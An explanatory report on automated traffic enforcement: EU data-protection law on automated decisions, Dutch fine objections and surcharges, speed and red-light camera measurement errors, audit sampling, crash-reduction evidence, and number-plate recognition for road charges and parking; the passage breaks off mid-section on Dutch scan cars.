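Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on legal authorisation. A legislature can therefore permit fines that no person has reviewed, as long as it protects the recipients in some other way.

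The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank decided to refuse the loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, Article 22 applies to a visa office that routinely refuses applicants with high risk scores, even if an officer formally issues each refusal. The ruling matters much less for factory inspections, because the GDPR protects people and not companies, and because an inspection itself imposes no penalty.

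Many fines fall outside the GDPR, however, because the Law Enforcement Directive applies when police or other competent authorities process data to detect or punish criminal offences. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless the law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. A country cannot avoid the directive just by calling a fine administrative. In a 2021 Latvian case about penalty points, the Court of Justice looked at the nature of traffic offences and treated them as criminal for data protection purposes. Mulder fines therefore probably fall under the directive, despite their administrative form.

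Neither law requires a human to be involved before the fine is issued. A legislature can satisfy both with a procedure in which someone looks at the case only after the recipient complains.

The EU's AI Act covers only part of this field. It does not apply to software that only executes rules written by people, such as the software that sets fines in the Dutch system. A camera that recognises a phone in a driver's hand uses machine learning, but no entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses plainly describes it. The list includes systems that help examine visa applications or assess the risk posed by a traveller. For these, the Act requires human oversight and gives people a right to an explanation of decisions. Under the Act's recitals, tools for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

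The main duties for the listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. That would mainly help companies that rely on contracts, because the exception for decisions authorised by law would not change.

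### Objection as the substitute for prior review

A Dutch driver can contest a fine first with the public prosecutor, then before a district judge and, if the fine exceeds €110, before the appeal court. The court charges no fee, but the judge will hear the case only after the driver has deposited security. CJIB sends no evidence with the fine. Drivers can view camera photographs online, but for other offences they usually have to object before they can see the officer's statement. One representative told DSP-groep that they often file an objection without arguments just to obtain the file.

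A right to object to a fine has little effect if nobody has to consider the objection. In three judgments in 2012, the European Court of Human Rights found that France had denied motorists access to a court. The motorists had contested camera fines and paid the required deposit, but the official in charge declared their objections inadmissible and treated the deposits as payment, which closed the cases before a judge could see them.

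In 2023, Dutch drivers and vehicle keepers objected to just over 6% of fines. The prosecutor annulled a third of those, which is about 2% of all fines, or some 160,000 a year if the total is 8 million. Fewer than 1% of fines reached a judge.

The actual error rate could be higher or lower than the 2%. Some fines are annulled even though the detection was correct, for example because a rental firm produced its contract or the fine was unreasonable in the circumstances. Mistaken fines can also stand because the recipient paid anyway or lost on a formality. DSP-groep found that objections on behalf of companies and drivers of leased cars regularly fail because of defects in the paperwork authorising the representative, even if the substance is strong.

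The relation can be written as:

true error rate = 2% × a ÷ (c × s)

Here *a* is the share of annulments that correct a real mistake, *c* is the share of wrongly fined people who object, and *s* is the share of their objections that succeed. The observed 2% is compatible with very different combinations (the values for *a*, *c* and *s* are invented):

| a | c | s | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
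| 25% | 80% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 20% | 70% | 10.7% |

The share of people who object to their fines is probably the most important unknown. Contesting a €40 fine with a one-in-three chance of success is worth about €13 on average, which is little for an evening of paperwork. People who read Dutch badly or do not open official letters are even less likely to object. The rate also depends on the supply of lawyers, because no-cure, no-pay firms handle many of these cases. The state recently made large cuts to the legal costs it reimburses. If those firms withdraw, objections and annulments may fall even if the cameras become no more accurate.

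Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Delahaye's figure of nearly 20% for France is three times the Dutch one, mostly because the two countries have different rules on keeper liability. Two-thirds of the French objections named another driver, which Dutch law doesn't accept as a defence. Without them, the French rate is between 6% and 7%, about the same as the Dutch. To estimate the error rate itself, an agency would have to re-examine a random sample of fines, including paid ones.

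### Surcharges for people who do not respond

People who neither pay nor object soon owe much more. The law adds 50% to an unpaid fine, then doubles the new total if the debtor still doesn't pay, so a fine of €100 becomes €150 and then €300. The increases are automatic, so nobody first considers whether the person is unwilling to pay, unable to pay or unaware of the fine.

The last of these can happen quite easily. CJIB sends the fine to the keeper's address in the vehicle register and, if the letter comes back, to the address in the population register. If that letter comes back too, the law treats the keeper as knowing about the fine. Somebody wrongly fined can therefore lose the right to object and end up owing three times the amount without ever seeing a letter about it, and would still be counted among the 94% who did not contest.

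An owner who had scrapped a car or left a moped in pieces in a shed, but had not reported it properly, used to get a new fine for an uninsured vehicle every three months. The fines and surcharges for this single oversight piled up, and some people went to jail for not paying. RDW now imposes these fines twice a year, sends reminders and warnings, and contacts people who have had several fines in a row. According to *De Wet Mulder is ontspoord en verdient een sociale herziening* ("The Mulder Act has gone off the rails and deserves a social revision"), an article in a Dutch law journal, the government removed a safeguard in 1997 when it stopped requiring a judge's permission to take away a licence or vehicle, though it kept that requirement for detention. CJIB now uses detention only in exceptional cases, against people who can pay but refuse to.

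Most fines are paid without a surcharge. Within a year, 82.2% are paid after the first letter and another 6.4% after a reminder, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota bij Kamerbrief eerste ervaringen kwijtschelding ophogingen en andere toezegging* (2026), a briefing note for the responsible minister. At 6.4%, nearly half a million of the 7.6 million fines from 2025 would be paid with a surcharge. The remaining 11.4% are not paid either way within a year.

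Defenders of the surcharges point out that a system with millions of fines depends on people paying without a bailiff's involvement. After the government doubled the surcharge rates in 2011, the share of people who neither paid on time nor arranged to pay in instalments fell from 16% to 14%. That is a small improvement for a doubling, and other changes may explain part of it. CJIB, the agency that collects the fines, argues in *Verkeersboetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026) for lower surcharges because they are higher than those on other penalties. Under Dutch criminal law, the first surcharge is only €20.

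Since June 2025 CJIB has been able to waive surcharges in cases of force majeure or disproportionate hardship. By the end of February 2026 it had received about 760 requests, of which it had granted nearly 390 and refused about 160 (Tweede Kamer, 2026). It therefore granted about 70% of the requests it had decided. There were very few requests compared with the hundreds of thousands of surcharges in the same nine months, and the remedy again requires people to write in after they have failed to respond to several letters. A free reminder before the first surcharge, which the ministry planned to test from July 2026, would reach everyone who has a working address.

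The surcharges may also be unlawful. A court in The Hague has asked the Supreme Court whether they are compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. On 3 July 2026 the advocate-general, who advises the Supreme Court, concluded that they are more than a collection measure because they are deterrent and punitive, according to the parliamentary question that Van Weel answered in August. If the Supreme Court agrees, the fair-trial guarantees in Article 6 may apply to the surcharge itself. The state would then have to justify adding a second, larger punishment that no official has considered. The case was still pending when the minister replied.

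Money is the main political obstacle to lowering the surcharges. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid noted that parliament had repeatedly called for lower surcharges but that no funds were available. Dagblad010's *Verkeersboete minder omhoog bij niet-betalen, vinden PRO en CDA* (2026) reported that in October 2026 two members of parliament, Abdi and Straatman, proposed halving them, which would cost the treasury about €46 million a year. That would restore the rates that applied when the European Court decided *Falk*, and an unpaid €100 fine would rise to at most €187.50.

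## Measuring speed and red-light offences and catching false measurements

A driver who contests a camera fine usually has to dispute a measurement, and the agency holds nearly all the evidence about it. Cameras sometimes get the speed wrong, but several of the largest failures of recent years had other causes, such as an outdated speed limit, a missing certificate or a wrongly typed location.

### From the radar echo to the notice

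A speed camera measures a vehicle's speed, and the system subtracts a tolerance. If the result is still too high, the system keeps a photograph of the vehicle. Number-plate recognition software then reads the plate, a register supplies the keeper's name and address, and the agency sends a notice.

Many cameras measure speed by radar. The device sends out a radio wave, and the echo from an approaching car comes back at a slightly higher frequency. This difference, the Doppler shift, is proportional to the car's speed:

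Δf = 2 × v × f × cos θ ÷ c

Here *v* is the speed of the car, *f* the transmitted frequency, *c* the speed of light and θ the angle between the beam and the direction of travel. At 24.125 GHz, a common radar frequency, a car driving straight at the device shifts the frequency of the echo by about 45 Hz for every km/h.

A roadside radar points across the lane, so the shift corresponds to only part of the car's speed. The software corrects for this by dividing by the cosine of the angle at which the installers were supposed to aim the device, θ₀:

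v = Δf × c ÷ (2 × f × cos θ₀)

If the beam's real angle to the road is θ and the device is set for θ₀, the recorded speed equals the true speed times cos θ ÷ cos θ₀. A beam that is too close to parallel with the road therefore makes cars appear faster than they are.

Average-speed cameras read the plate at two points and divide the distance by the time:

v = d ÷ t

A car can't average 110 km/h without reaching 110 km/h somewhere, so a correct average never exceeds the driver's highest speed. To avoid overstating the average, the calculation has to use the shortest path a car could take, including the inside of every bend, and the two clocks have to agree.

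Dutch and German authorities deduct 3 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones. In the table, each driver is travelling exactly at the limit.

| Fault | True speed (km/h) | Recorded speed | After the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar aimed at 18° instead of 20° | 50 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| Radar aimed at 10° instead of 20° | 50 | 52.4 | 49.4 |
| 1,000 m section entered as 1,010 m | 100 | 101.0 | 98.0 |
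| Second clock 1 second behind, 1 km section | 100 | 102.9 | 99.8 |
| Second clock 2 seconds behind, 1 km section | 100 | 105.9 | 102.7 |
| Second clock 2 seconds behind, 5 km section | 100 | 101.1 | 98.1 |

Only the two-second clock error on the short section leads to a fine. A driver doing exactly 50 km/h would be fined only if the radar were misaimed by about 15 degrees. Small errors matter more to people already slightly over the limit. Someone driving at 52.5 km/h would not be fined by a correctly aimed radar, but an aiming error of two degrees would raise the measured speed after the deduction to 50.1 km/h.

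The deduction does not protect against large errors. A radar beam can bounce off the flat side of a truck, or the software can assign one vehicle's speed to another. The photograph is supposed to reveal such errors, so the French centre at Rennes drops files that show several vehicles.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) describes how the city's contractor, Verra Mobility, screens every event before city technicians review the ones it accepted. A notice goes out only if the plate, make and model match the state's vehicle records. This catches many misread plates, because the wrong plate will usually belong to a different kind of car. New York fines only drivers more than 10 mph over the limit, which leaves much more room for measurement error than the Dutch and German deductions do.

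### How a short yellow creates offences

A red-light camera normally takes one picture of the car before the stop line and another in the junction, both with the light showing red. Without the first picture, a driver who had entered legally on yellow could look like an offender. Whether a driver could have avoided the offence depends largely on the length of the yellow phase, for which US traffic engineers commonly use this formula:

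Y = t + v ÷ (2a + 2gG)

*Y* is the length of the yellow phase in seconds, *t* the driver's reaction time (usually 1 second), *v* the approach speed, *a* a comfortable braking rate (3.05 m/s²), *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *G* the slope of the road, positive for uphill. On a level road at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), *Y* is 3.3 seconds.

At that speed a driver needs 45.5 metres to react and stop. The car covers the same distance during a 3.3-second yellow phase, so a driver who is too close to stop can still reach the line before the light turns red. If the yellow phase lasts only 2.8 seconds, the car covers 38.6 metres. Drivers between 38.6 and 45.5 metres from the line when the light turns yellow can then neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before it turns red.

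In an invented example, 600 vehicles an hour use each of two lanes, and the light goes through 40 cycles an hour. On average, 3.3 drivers per lane per hour will be in that stretch of road when the yellow appears, or about 67 across both lanes in ten busy hours. If half of them brake hard and stop, the rest will commit about 33 offences a day that a correct yellow would have prevented. These drivers all cross the line within half a second of the light turning red, so a grace period of 0.3 seconds would spare about 60% of them.

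Chicago had a similar problem with a much smaller shortfall. The city's minimum yellow light was 3 seconds, but after changing contractors it began to accept violations with a recorded yellow as short as 2.9 seconds. In 2014, its inspector general found that this had produced about 77,000 additional tickets, worth $7.7 million.

The standard formula also assumes that drivers keep their speed through the junction. Mats Järlström, an engineer in Oregon whose wife had received a red-light ticket, showed that it gives too little time to drivers who slow down for a turn. In 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers, the profession's main US body, adopted an extended version:

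Y = t + (v − u ÷ 2) ÷ a

Here *u* is the car's speed as it enters the junction. For a driver who slows from 50 to 20 km/h, the yellow light should last 4.6 seconds instead of 3.3.

An agency can look for yellow lights that are too short by plotting offences in its data against the time since the light turned red. A large cluster in the first half second suggests a timing problem, while offences several seconds into the red suggest inattention or recklessness. In Philadelphia, Retting and colleagues (2008) found that lengthening the yellow by about a second cut red-light violations by 36%. Cameras then removed 96% of the remaining violations, so a city gains from correcting the yellow first but will probably still have offenders to catch.

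### Type approval, calibration and the second photograph

For type approval, a national authority or laboratory tests a camera design by comparing sample units with a reference instrument, for example on a track and at different temperatures. It then approves the hardware with a particular version of the software. Each unit also needs instrument calibration, a check against a known standard, before it goes into service and at regular intervals afterwards. New York's contractor does this once a year. Italian law allowed some speed-measuring devices to operate without periodic checks until 2015, when the Constitutional Court ruled that all of them must be checked periodically.

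A certificate shows that the device was accurate on the day of the test. If the device fails its next test, the fault could have begun at any time in between. For a camera that issues 100 fines a day and is tested once a year, a failed test could put up to 36,500 fines in doubt.

Two photographs allow a check on the radar's speed reading in each case. Older British Gatso cameras take them half a second apart, and white lines on the road at known intervals show how far the car has moved. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 6.9 metres in that time. If a reviewer can judge the distance only to within half a metre, the calculated speed may be off by 3.6 km/h. The check is too coarse to settle a borderline case, but it easily exposes a radar reading that is wrong by 20 km/h. It relies on the camera's clock but not on the radar.

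Somebody has to check the images to catch a false measurement. Baltimore once ticketed a driver for travelling at 38 mph when the photographs and video showed the car stopped at a red light.

### An outdated speed limit on English motorways

On some English motorways and A-roads, electronic signs show a speed limit that changes with the traffic, and cameras have to apply the limit that was on display when a car passed. Lightwood's ministerial statement to Parliament in December 2025, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, disclosed that the cameras and signs had sometimes been out of sync. Some drivers had too little time to react to a new limit, and cameras recorded others as speeding under a limit that no longer applied.

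The statement put wrongful activations since 2021 at about 2,650. *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), a press release from the road operator National Highways, called the delay "slight". Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* put it at around ten seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel 270 metres, and gave the example of a driver who sees a 60 mph limit while the camera is still enforcing 40 mph.

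Neither an annual calibration nor a second photograph would have revealed this fault, because the cameras could measure the speed correctly and still apply the wrong limit. Finding it required comparing camera records with the signs' logs. The fault was discovered after someone challenged a speeding case on the M5.

The operator, National Highways, was slow to react. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a blog post hostile to National Highways, quotes extensively from Tracey Westall's independent, government-commissioned review. According to the review, National Highways first learned of an issue in January 2025, and National Highways and others missed ten opportunities to bring the problem under control. National Highways told the transport department in September and stopped sending the data to the police on 17 October. Westall blamed incorrect assumptions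 about the problem's cause and scale, among other failings.

Lightwood pointed out that the affected cameras had activated about 6 million times in the same period, so fewer than 0.1% of activations were wrong. The share was about 0.044%, or one in 2,260, and not all of the wrong activations led to a fine. But the fault could arise only around a change of speed limit, so the error rate among activations at those times must have been much higher. The total number of errors may grow, because the Department for Transport has extended the search back to 2019, when an upgrade introduced the fault.

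Beyond the 2,650 cases, police forces cancelled pending prosecutions and tens of thousands of places on speed awareness courses, whether or not the fault had affected them. In October 2026, Ames (2026) reported in *Speed camera go-slow continues* that the approved solution was still not in place on the 154 affected cameras. The following month, the government announced that testing had found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office revoked the system's type approval. Jervis (2026) noted in *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* that this in effect makes the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers.

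### Invalid fines for drivers who may have been speeding

In Ireland, a new average-speed system on the N17 road began issuing fines in December 2024. Its original camera had a faulty focus mechanism, and the replacement had no valid calibration certificate. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that this affected 1,871 notices. The operator told the Connaught Telegraph (2025) that the camera's radar component had since passed its test "without issue". The measured speeds were therefore probably right, but the authorities lacked the certificate required to prove it.

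A second Irish case arose from a data-entry error rather than a false measurement. After a query in June 2025, the police, An Garda Síochána (2025), found that someone had entered the wrong location for a camera on the N25. They revoked more than 900 fines, according to The Irish Times' *Garda revokes more than 900 speed camera fines on stretch of N25* (2025). *C&AG* (Cunningham, 2026) describes how Ireland's state auditor reported more than 2,700 invalidated offences in September 2026. The cameras in these two cases probably account for most or all of them.

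Italy has a similar problem on a national scale. Its highway code accepts speed readings as evidence if they come from "duly certified" devices (*omologate*). The transport ministry had long treated its simpler approval procedure as equivalent to certification. In April 2024 the Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, ruled that it was not, and upheld the annulment of a fine for driving at 97 km/h in a 90 km/h zone near Treviso. The court reasoned that approval does not require the same tests as certification, which establishes that a device is accurate. The court's later rulings followed this one.

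Under the decision, drivers who appealed in time could have a fine cancelled if the device was approved but not certified. Critics could fairly say that this let speeding drivers escape fines on a technicality, since nobody had shown that the Treviso camera was wrong. But few drivers can test a camera themselves, so the state's test is their main protection.

The Irish and Italian fines were legally defective, but most of the drivers were probably speeding. In England, a driver could keep to the limit on the sign and still trigger the camera.

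### Baltimore's wrong readings and wrong limits

Some of Baltimore's speed cameras measured speeds wrongly. The problem came to light in 2012, when the Baltimore Sun found at least seven of the city's 83 cameras prone to fining drivers who were not speeding, according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014). The contractor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, acknowledged a 5.2% error rate at five cameras. That rate almost certainly refers to tickets, although *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors* describes it as one in twenty passing vehicles. The five cameras had issued at least 15,000 tickets, so about 780 would have been wrong.

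A programming error at another camera, on Cold Spring Lane, mixed up speed limits of 25 and 30 mph. The city had to void about 6,000 tickets, according to The Recycler's *Xerox traffic cameras issue incorrect speeding tickets* (2013). That was far more than were cancelled because of the errors Xerox had admitted at the five cameras.

The URS audit, which put the error rate at more than 10%, covered much more of the system. Broadwater and Calvert (2014), in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*, reported that URS examined nearly 1,000 tickets that 37 of the cameras issued on one randomly chosen day in 2012. URS could vouch for about 64% of them and found another 26% questionable. Twelve cameras had no errors, while the worst had an error rate of 58%. The city issued about 700,000 tickets that fiscal year, so a 10% error rate would mean 70,000 wrongful tickets and $2.8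 million in fines.

Baltimore later restarted its cameras. In 2018, figures from the city comptroller suggested an error rate of at least 2.9%, according to *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*, an article on a site critical of traffic cameras. The 24,237 errors in the title occurred over ten months and may include violations that reviewers rejected before a ticket went out.

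### Estimating the rate of wrongful fines from a sample

Baltimore's audit was basically well designed because it examined issued tickets whether or not anyone had complained. For such an audit, an agency numbers all the fines it issued in a period and has a computer pick some at random. Examiners who had no part in the original decisions then check the pictures, recalculate the speed, compare the plate with the vehicle, and confirm the location and the calibration record. They also use a source other than the camera to check the speed limit at the time of the recorded offence. They should record "cannot verify" separately from "wrong". In Baltimore, the error rate is about 10% if all the questionable tickets are counted as correct and 36% if they are all counted as wrong.

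The required sample size is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

where *p* is the expected error rate and *E* the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. An agency that expects 2% and wants to know the rate to within half a percentage point needs about 3,000 fines. The total number of fines hardly matters, so the same sample would do for a city or a country.

If the examiners find 60 wrongful fines among 3,000, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 2.6% by Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. If the agency issued a million fines, that range would mean about 16,000 to 26,000 were wrong.

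This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they usually cluster at particular cameras. With 100 errors in 1,000 tickets, the interval for Baltimore would be 8.3% to 12.0% if errors were independent. A standard correction for clustering divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of tickets per camera and ρ measures how alike tickets from the same camera are. The auditors looked at about 27 tickets per camera, so if ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 tickets carry as much information as 278 independent ones, and the interval widens to 6.5%–13.5%.

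The mayor's office had some reason to call the audit inconclusive, since it covered one day and fewer than half the cameras. But city officials had claimed an error rate below 0.25%, and even the bottom of the wider interval is 26 times that. A review of only 1,200 tickets could have supported their claim if it had found no errors, because when examiners find none in *n* fines, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence.

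Random samples often miss rare faults. At the English rate of one wrongful activation in 2,260, a random sample of 1,000 would include none about 64% of the time. An agency also needs to add cases from situations where errors are likely, such as the minute after a change of speed limit, a software update or the installation of a new camera. It should analyse these cases separately so that they do not distort the overall rate.

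Auditors can apply the same method to offenders the system lets go. The contractor Verra Mobility rejected 36.6% of all speeding events in New York in 2022. The New York City Comptroller examined 195 rejections from a six-week period, none of which city technicians had seen. The contractor had wrongly rejected 12 of them and could not document its reasons for another 11. For example, it had classed a postal van as an emergency vehicle, and a vehicle was present in four of ten cases it had marked "no vehicle present".

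### Whether speed cameras reduce crashes

Authorities often install cameras where there have recently been many crashes, which makes the cameras' effect hard to measure. A junction that averages four crashes a year will sometimes have eight. If a city puts up a camera after such a year, the number will probably fall by about half even if the camera does nothing. Good studies correct for this regression to the mean by using several years of earlier data or by comparing camera sites with similar sites that have no cameras.

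Wilson and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010), covered 35 studies, none of them a randomised trial. All 28 studies that measured crashes found fewer near the cameras, with reductions of 8% to 49% for all crashes and 11% to 44% for those causing death or serious injury. The reviewers judged the studies too varied, and often too weak, to combine into one figure. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Høye combined results and found 20% fewer crashes at fixed cameras. On roads with average-speed enforcement, crashes fell by 30%, and those causing death or serious injury fell by 56%.

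A British estimate for average-speed cameras is lower, at 36% fewer fatal and serious collisions. It comes from a review for the transport department, cited in Road Safety GB's *Government should review national speed limits ‘as soon as possible’* (2018). Austin-Morgan's *Speed cameras* (2026) mentions a 2023 College of Policing meta-analysis that also found fewer injury collisions, but does not give the effect size.

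Drivers may brake for a fixed camera and speed up again afterwards. Tang's *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017), a study of more than 2,000 British cameras, found 17% to 39% fewer accidents within 500 metres, but signs of an increase beyond 1.5 kilometres. Average-speed cameras give drivers little reason to brake only briefly, which may explain their larger effect.

Speed cameras near schools in Toronto reduced the share of drivers over the limit by 45%, according to a 2025 study in *Injury Prevention*. That should reduce injuries, although the study did not measure them.

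The New York audit's safety evidence is weaker. Daily notices per fixed camera site fell from 123 in 2014 to fewer than 10 in 2022, which the comptroller took as a sign of deterrence. But the programme grew from 20 school zones to 750 over roughly the same period. If the city started with the worst places, the average would have fallen even without deterrence. The auditors also noted that only 8 of 45 sampled crashes occurred near a camera, which means little without knowing how much of the city's traffic passes near one.

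### Red-light cameras and the Houston study

Red-light cameras have a more mixed effect, because drivers who brake suddenly to avoid a fine may be hit from behind. A 2020 systematic review by Cohn and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration found that the cameras reduced right-angle crashes by 24% and all injury crashes by 20%, but increased rear-end crashes by 19%. An earlier US government study of 132 junctions, by Council and colleagues (2005), also found fewer right-angle crashes and more rear-end crashes, but estimated a net benefit of about $39,000 per junction per year because right-angle crashes tend to be more severe.

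*Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) found less favourable results in Houston. The city switched off all its cameras at once after voters ended the programme in a 2010 referendum. Because this decision did not depend on each junction's recent crash record, the study largely avoids the problem of regression to the mean. Using 12 years of police data, it found that right-angle crashes rose by 26% after the cameras went off, while all other crashes fell by 18%. It found no evidence that the cameras had reduced total crashes or injuries.

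Defenders of the cameras reply that a crash total counts a dented bumper the same as a fatal side impact. That is a good objection to counting crashes, but it does not explain why the study also found no reduction in injuries. Defenders also argue that drivers may become more careful at every junction in a city with cameras. If so, comparing junctions with and without cameras in the same city would understate the benefit.

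Hu and Cicchino, of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, avoided that problem in 2017 by comparing whole cities. In 14 cities that had switched off their cameras, the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes was 30% higher than it would have been had the programmes continued, and the rate of all fatal crashes at junctions with traffic lights was 16% higher. Fatal crashes are too rare for a study of one city to detect a change of this size reliably, so these findings and the Houston result can both be right. But the cities that gave up their cameras may have differed in other ways from those that kept them, and Houston's referendum offers a cleaner test of cause and effect. The case for red-light cameras is therefore strongest at junctions that have many right-angle crashes and a yellow phase that is already long enough.

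## Enforcing road charges, low-emission zones and parking by number plate

Cameras that enforce a road charge or paid parking read the plate of every vehicle, whereas a speed camera keeps a photograph only of vehicles it has measured above the limit. A fine can follow if a database shows no payment, permit or exemption for the plate. A camera can therefore read a plate correctly and still cause a wrongful fine, because the database is out of date or the driver had a good reason that no database records.

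### How software reads a plate

Number-plate recognition software first finds the plate in the picture. Many cameras use an infrared flash, because a plate's coating reflects far more of the light than the bodywork around it. The software then straightens the image, separates the characters and identifies each one, although newer neural networks often read the whole plate at once. It also gives the result a confidence score. National plate formats help it distinguish similar characters. For example, the third and fourth characters of a current British plate are always digits, so a round character there must be a zero, not the letter O. Finally, the software checks the plate number against a list.

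If errors in different characters are independent, the chance of reading the whole plate correctly is

P = pⁿ

where *p* is the chance of reading one character correctly and *n* is the number of characters. With seven characters, 99% accuracy per character gives only 93% per plate. To read 99.5% of plates correctly, the software has to get about 99.93% of characters right.

Suppose cameras read a million different vehicles a day at 99.5% accuracy and check them against a list of payers. Of these vehicles, 970,000 have paid and 30,000 have not. Suppose also that 40% of the misread plates match some other real vehicle, and that 2% of those other vehicles are on the list. (These figures are invented.)

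| What the camera reads | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plate, on the list | 965,150 | No fine |
| Correct plate, not on the list | 29,850 | Correct fine |
| Wrong plate that no vehicle has | 3,000 | No fine |
| Wrong plate of a vehicle on the list | 40 | No fine |
| Wrong plate of a vehicle not on the list | 1,960 | Fine for the wrong person |

Precision is 93.8%, so one fine in 16 goes to someone who had no reason to pay because their car was elsewhere. The other 3,040 misreads go unnoticed. The drivers of about 150 of the misread vehicles had not paid and are not fined.

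Whether a misread plate leads to a fine depends heavily on the type of list it is checked against. Most vehicles meet an emission zone's standard, so they would not be fined wherever they were. If 90% of the plates recorded by mistake belonged to such vehicles, only 200 misreads would lead to a fine and precision would be 99.3%. A misread is much more likely to lead to a fine in parking enforcement, because hardly any vehicle in the country has paid to park in a particular street at a particular moment.

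### London's congestion and emission charges

London has charged drivers to enter the city centre since 2003, and the daily charge rose to £18 in January 2026. The Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ), which has covered nearly all of London since August 2023, costs drivers of older, more polluting cars £12.50 a day. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, enforces both charges with about 4,000 cameras, according to TfL's *Road User Charging Re-let* (2025), a notice to potential contractors.

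Highways News' *TfL continues clampdown on persistent ULEZ penalty charge evaders* reported that more than 97% of vehicles seen in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) meet the emissions standards. The cameras read the plates of compliant vehicles too, but the system replaces those plates with a random code, according to TfL's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2022).

Drivers have to know about the charge and pay it themselves. If nobody pays within three days and the vehicle isn't on Auto Pay, TfL sends a penalty to the registered keeper, according to AutoTrade.ie's *530 vehicles seized from persistent penalty charge evaders in London's ULEZ*. Nearly two million drivers have signed up for Auto Pay, according to Honest John's *TfL now owed nearly £800m in unpaid ULEZ fines* (2025).

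It is unclear whether a person still looks at each case. When the congestion charge began, the contractor Capita had to check every notice by hand, according to The Independent's *Control centre staff get to work on the charge's litmus test*. Even so, 45 people received penalties before the scheme had started. Capita now says it verifies the images before billing, but does not say whether people do this. In its impact assessment, TfL ticked the box for profiling or automated decisions with a significant effect on people.

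Checking every penalty would be feasible. The BBC's *London drivers pay more than £70m in Ulez fines* reports almost one million penalties in 2024, probably for the emission zone alone. That is about 2,700 a day, so three reviewers working eight-hour days could spend half a minute on each.

Older figures that TfL released under freedom of information law give the best indication of how many penalties it cancels. Under the three charging schemes of the time, it accepted drivers' objections to 125,689 of 1.36 million penalties, or 9.2%. It accepted two-thirds of the objections it had decided. TfL can also cancel a correct penalty out of leniency, so, as with Dutch traffic fines, the share cancelled is not an error rate. Newer rates are hard to calculate. In *Transport for London* (2025), the regulator, ICO, upheld TfL's refusal to disclose how many penalties it had issued in a certain period.

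Drivers whose objections fail can appeal to an independent tribunal. It received 22,420 appeals in the year to March 2026 and allowed 38.5% of those it decided, according to the Road User Charging Adjudicators' *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). TfL did not contest 5,447 of the 6,949 successful appeals, and drivers won only about 12% of the appeals it did contest. TfL had already rejected an objection in all of these cases, so it evidently upholds thousands of penalties at internal review that it will not defend before the tribunal.

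The tribunal cannot consider mitigating circumstances. It mainly decides whether TfL received the right payment for the right vehicle, so drivers who typed the wrong plate or chose the wrong date usually lose. So do drivers who added a car to a basic TfL account and thought this had enrolled it in Auto Pay. In these cases the camera and the list both worked as designed, and the driver meant to pay.

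TfL defends the scheme by its results, estimating that roadside nitrogen dioxide across London in 2024 was 27% lower than in a modelled scenario without the zone. This estimate does not depend on how TfL treats mistaken penalties.

### New York's bills and Brussels' pause between fines

New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan below 60th Street in January 2025. Roughly half a million vehicles enter on a typical weekday, and most drivers pay through an electronic tag. Cameras photograph the plates of the other vehicles, and the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) posts the keeper a bill. At launch, the peak charge for a car was $9 with a tag and $13.50 by mail. A penalty follows only if the bill remains unpaid, so a misread plate first results in a small bill that the recipient can dispute. In London, a driver who does not know about the charge receives a penalty without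 first being billed.

Brussels introduced its low-emission zone in 2018. Cameras compared number plates with the vehicle register, and the keeper of a banned car faced a €350 fine. Keepers could be fined at most once every three months, which gave them time to receive the letter and change their behaviour. Cars from most other countries had to be registered in advance because the Belgian register did not contain their emissions data.

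### Scan cars in the Netherlands

Parking enforcement produces many more disputed cases. A scan car drives along a street, photographs parked cars and checks their plates against a national register of parking rights. One supplier says its car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. The driver switches the cameras on and off, partly to avoid recording oncoming traffic.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) estimates that scan cars in at least 40 Dutch municipalities make 250 to 375 million scans a year, leading to 3 to 5 million fines. The totals are extrapolated from nine municipalities that answered the regulator's questions. These fines are legally municipal tax assessments, so they are not included in the 7.6 million traffic fines that CJIB counted in 2025. Each parking fine costs up to €78.80 plus the unpaid parking fee.

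If the register shows a parking right, the system deletes the photographs. Otherwise a person always assesses the case, but in different ways:

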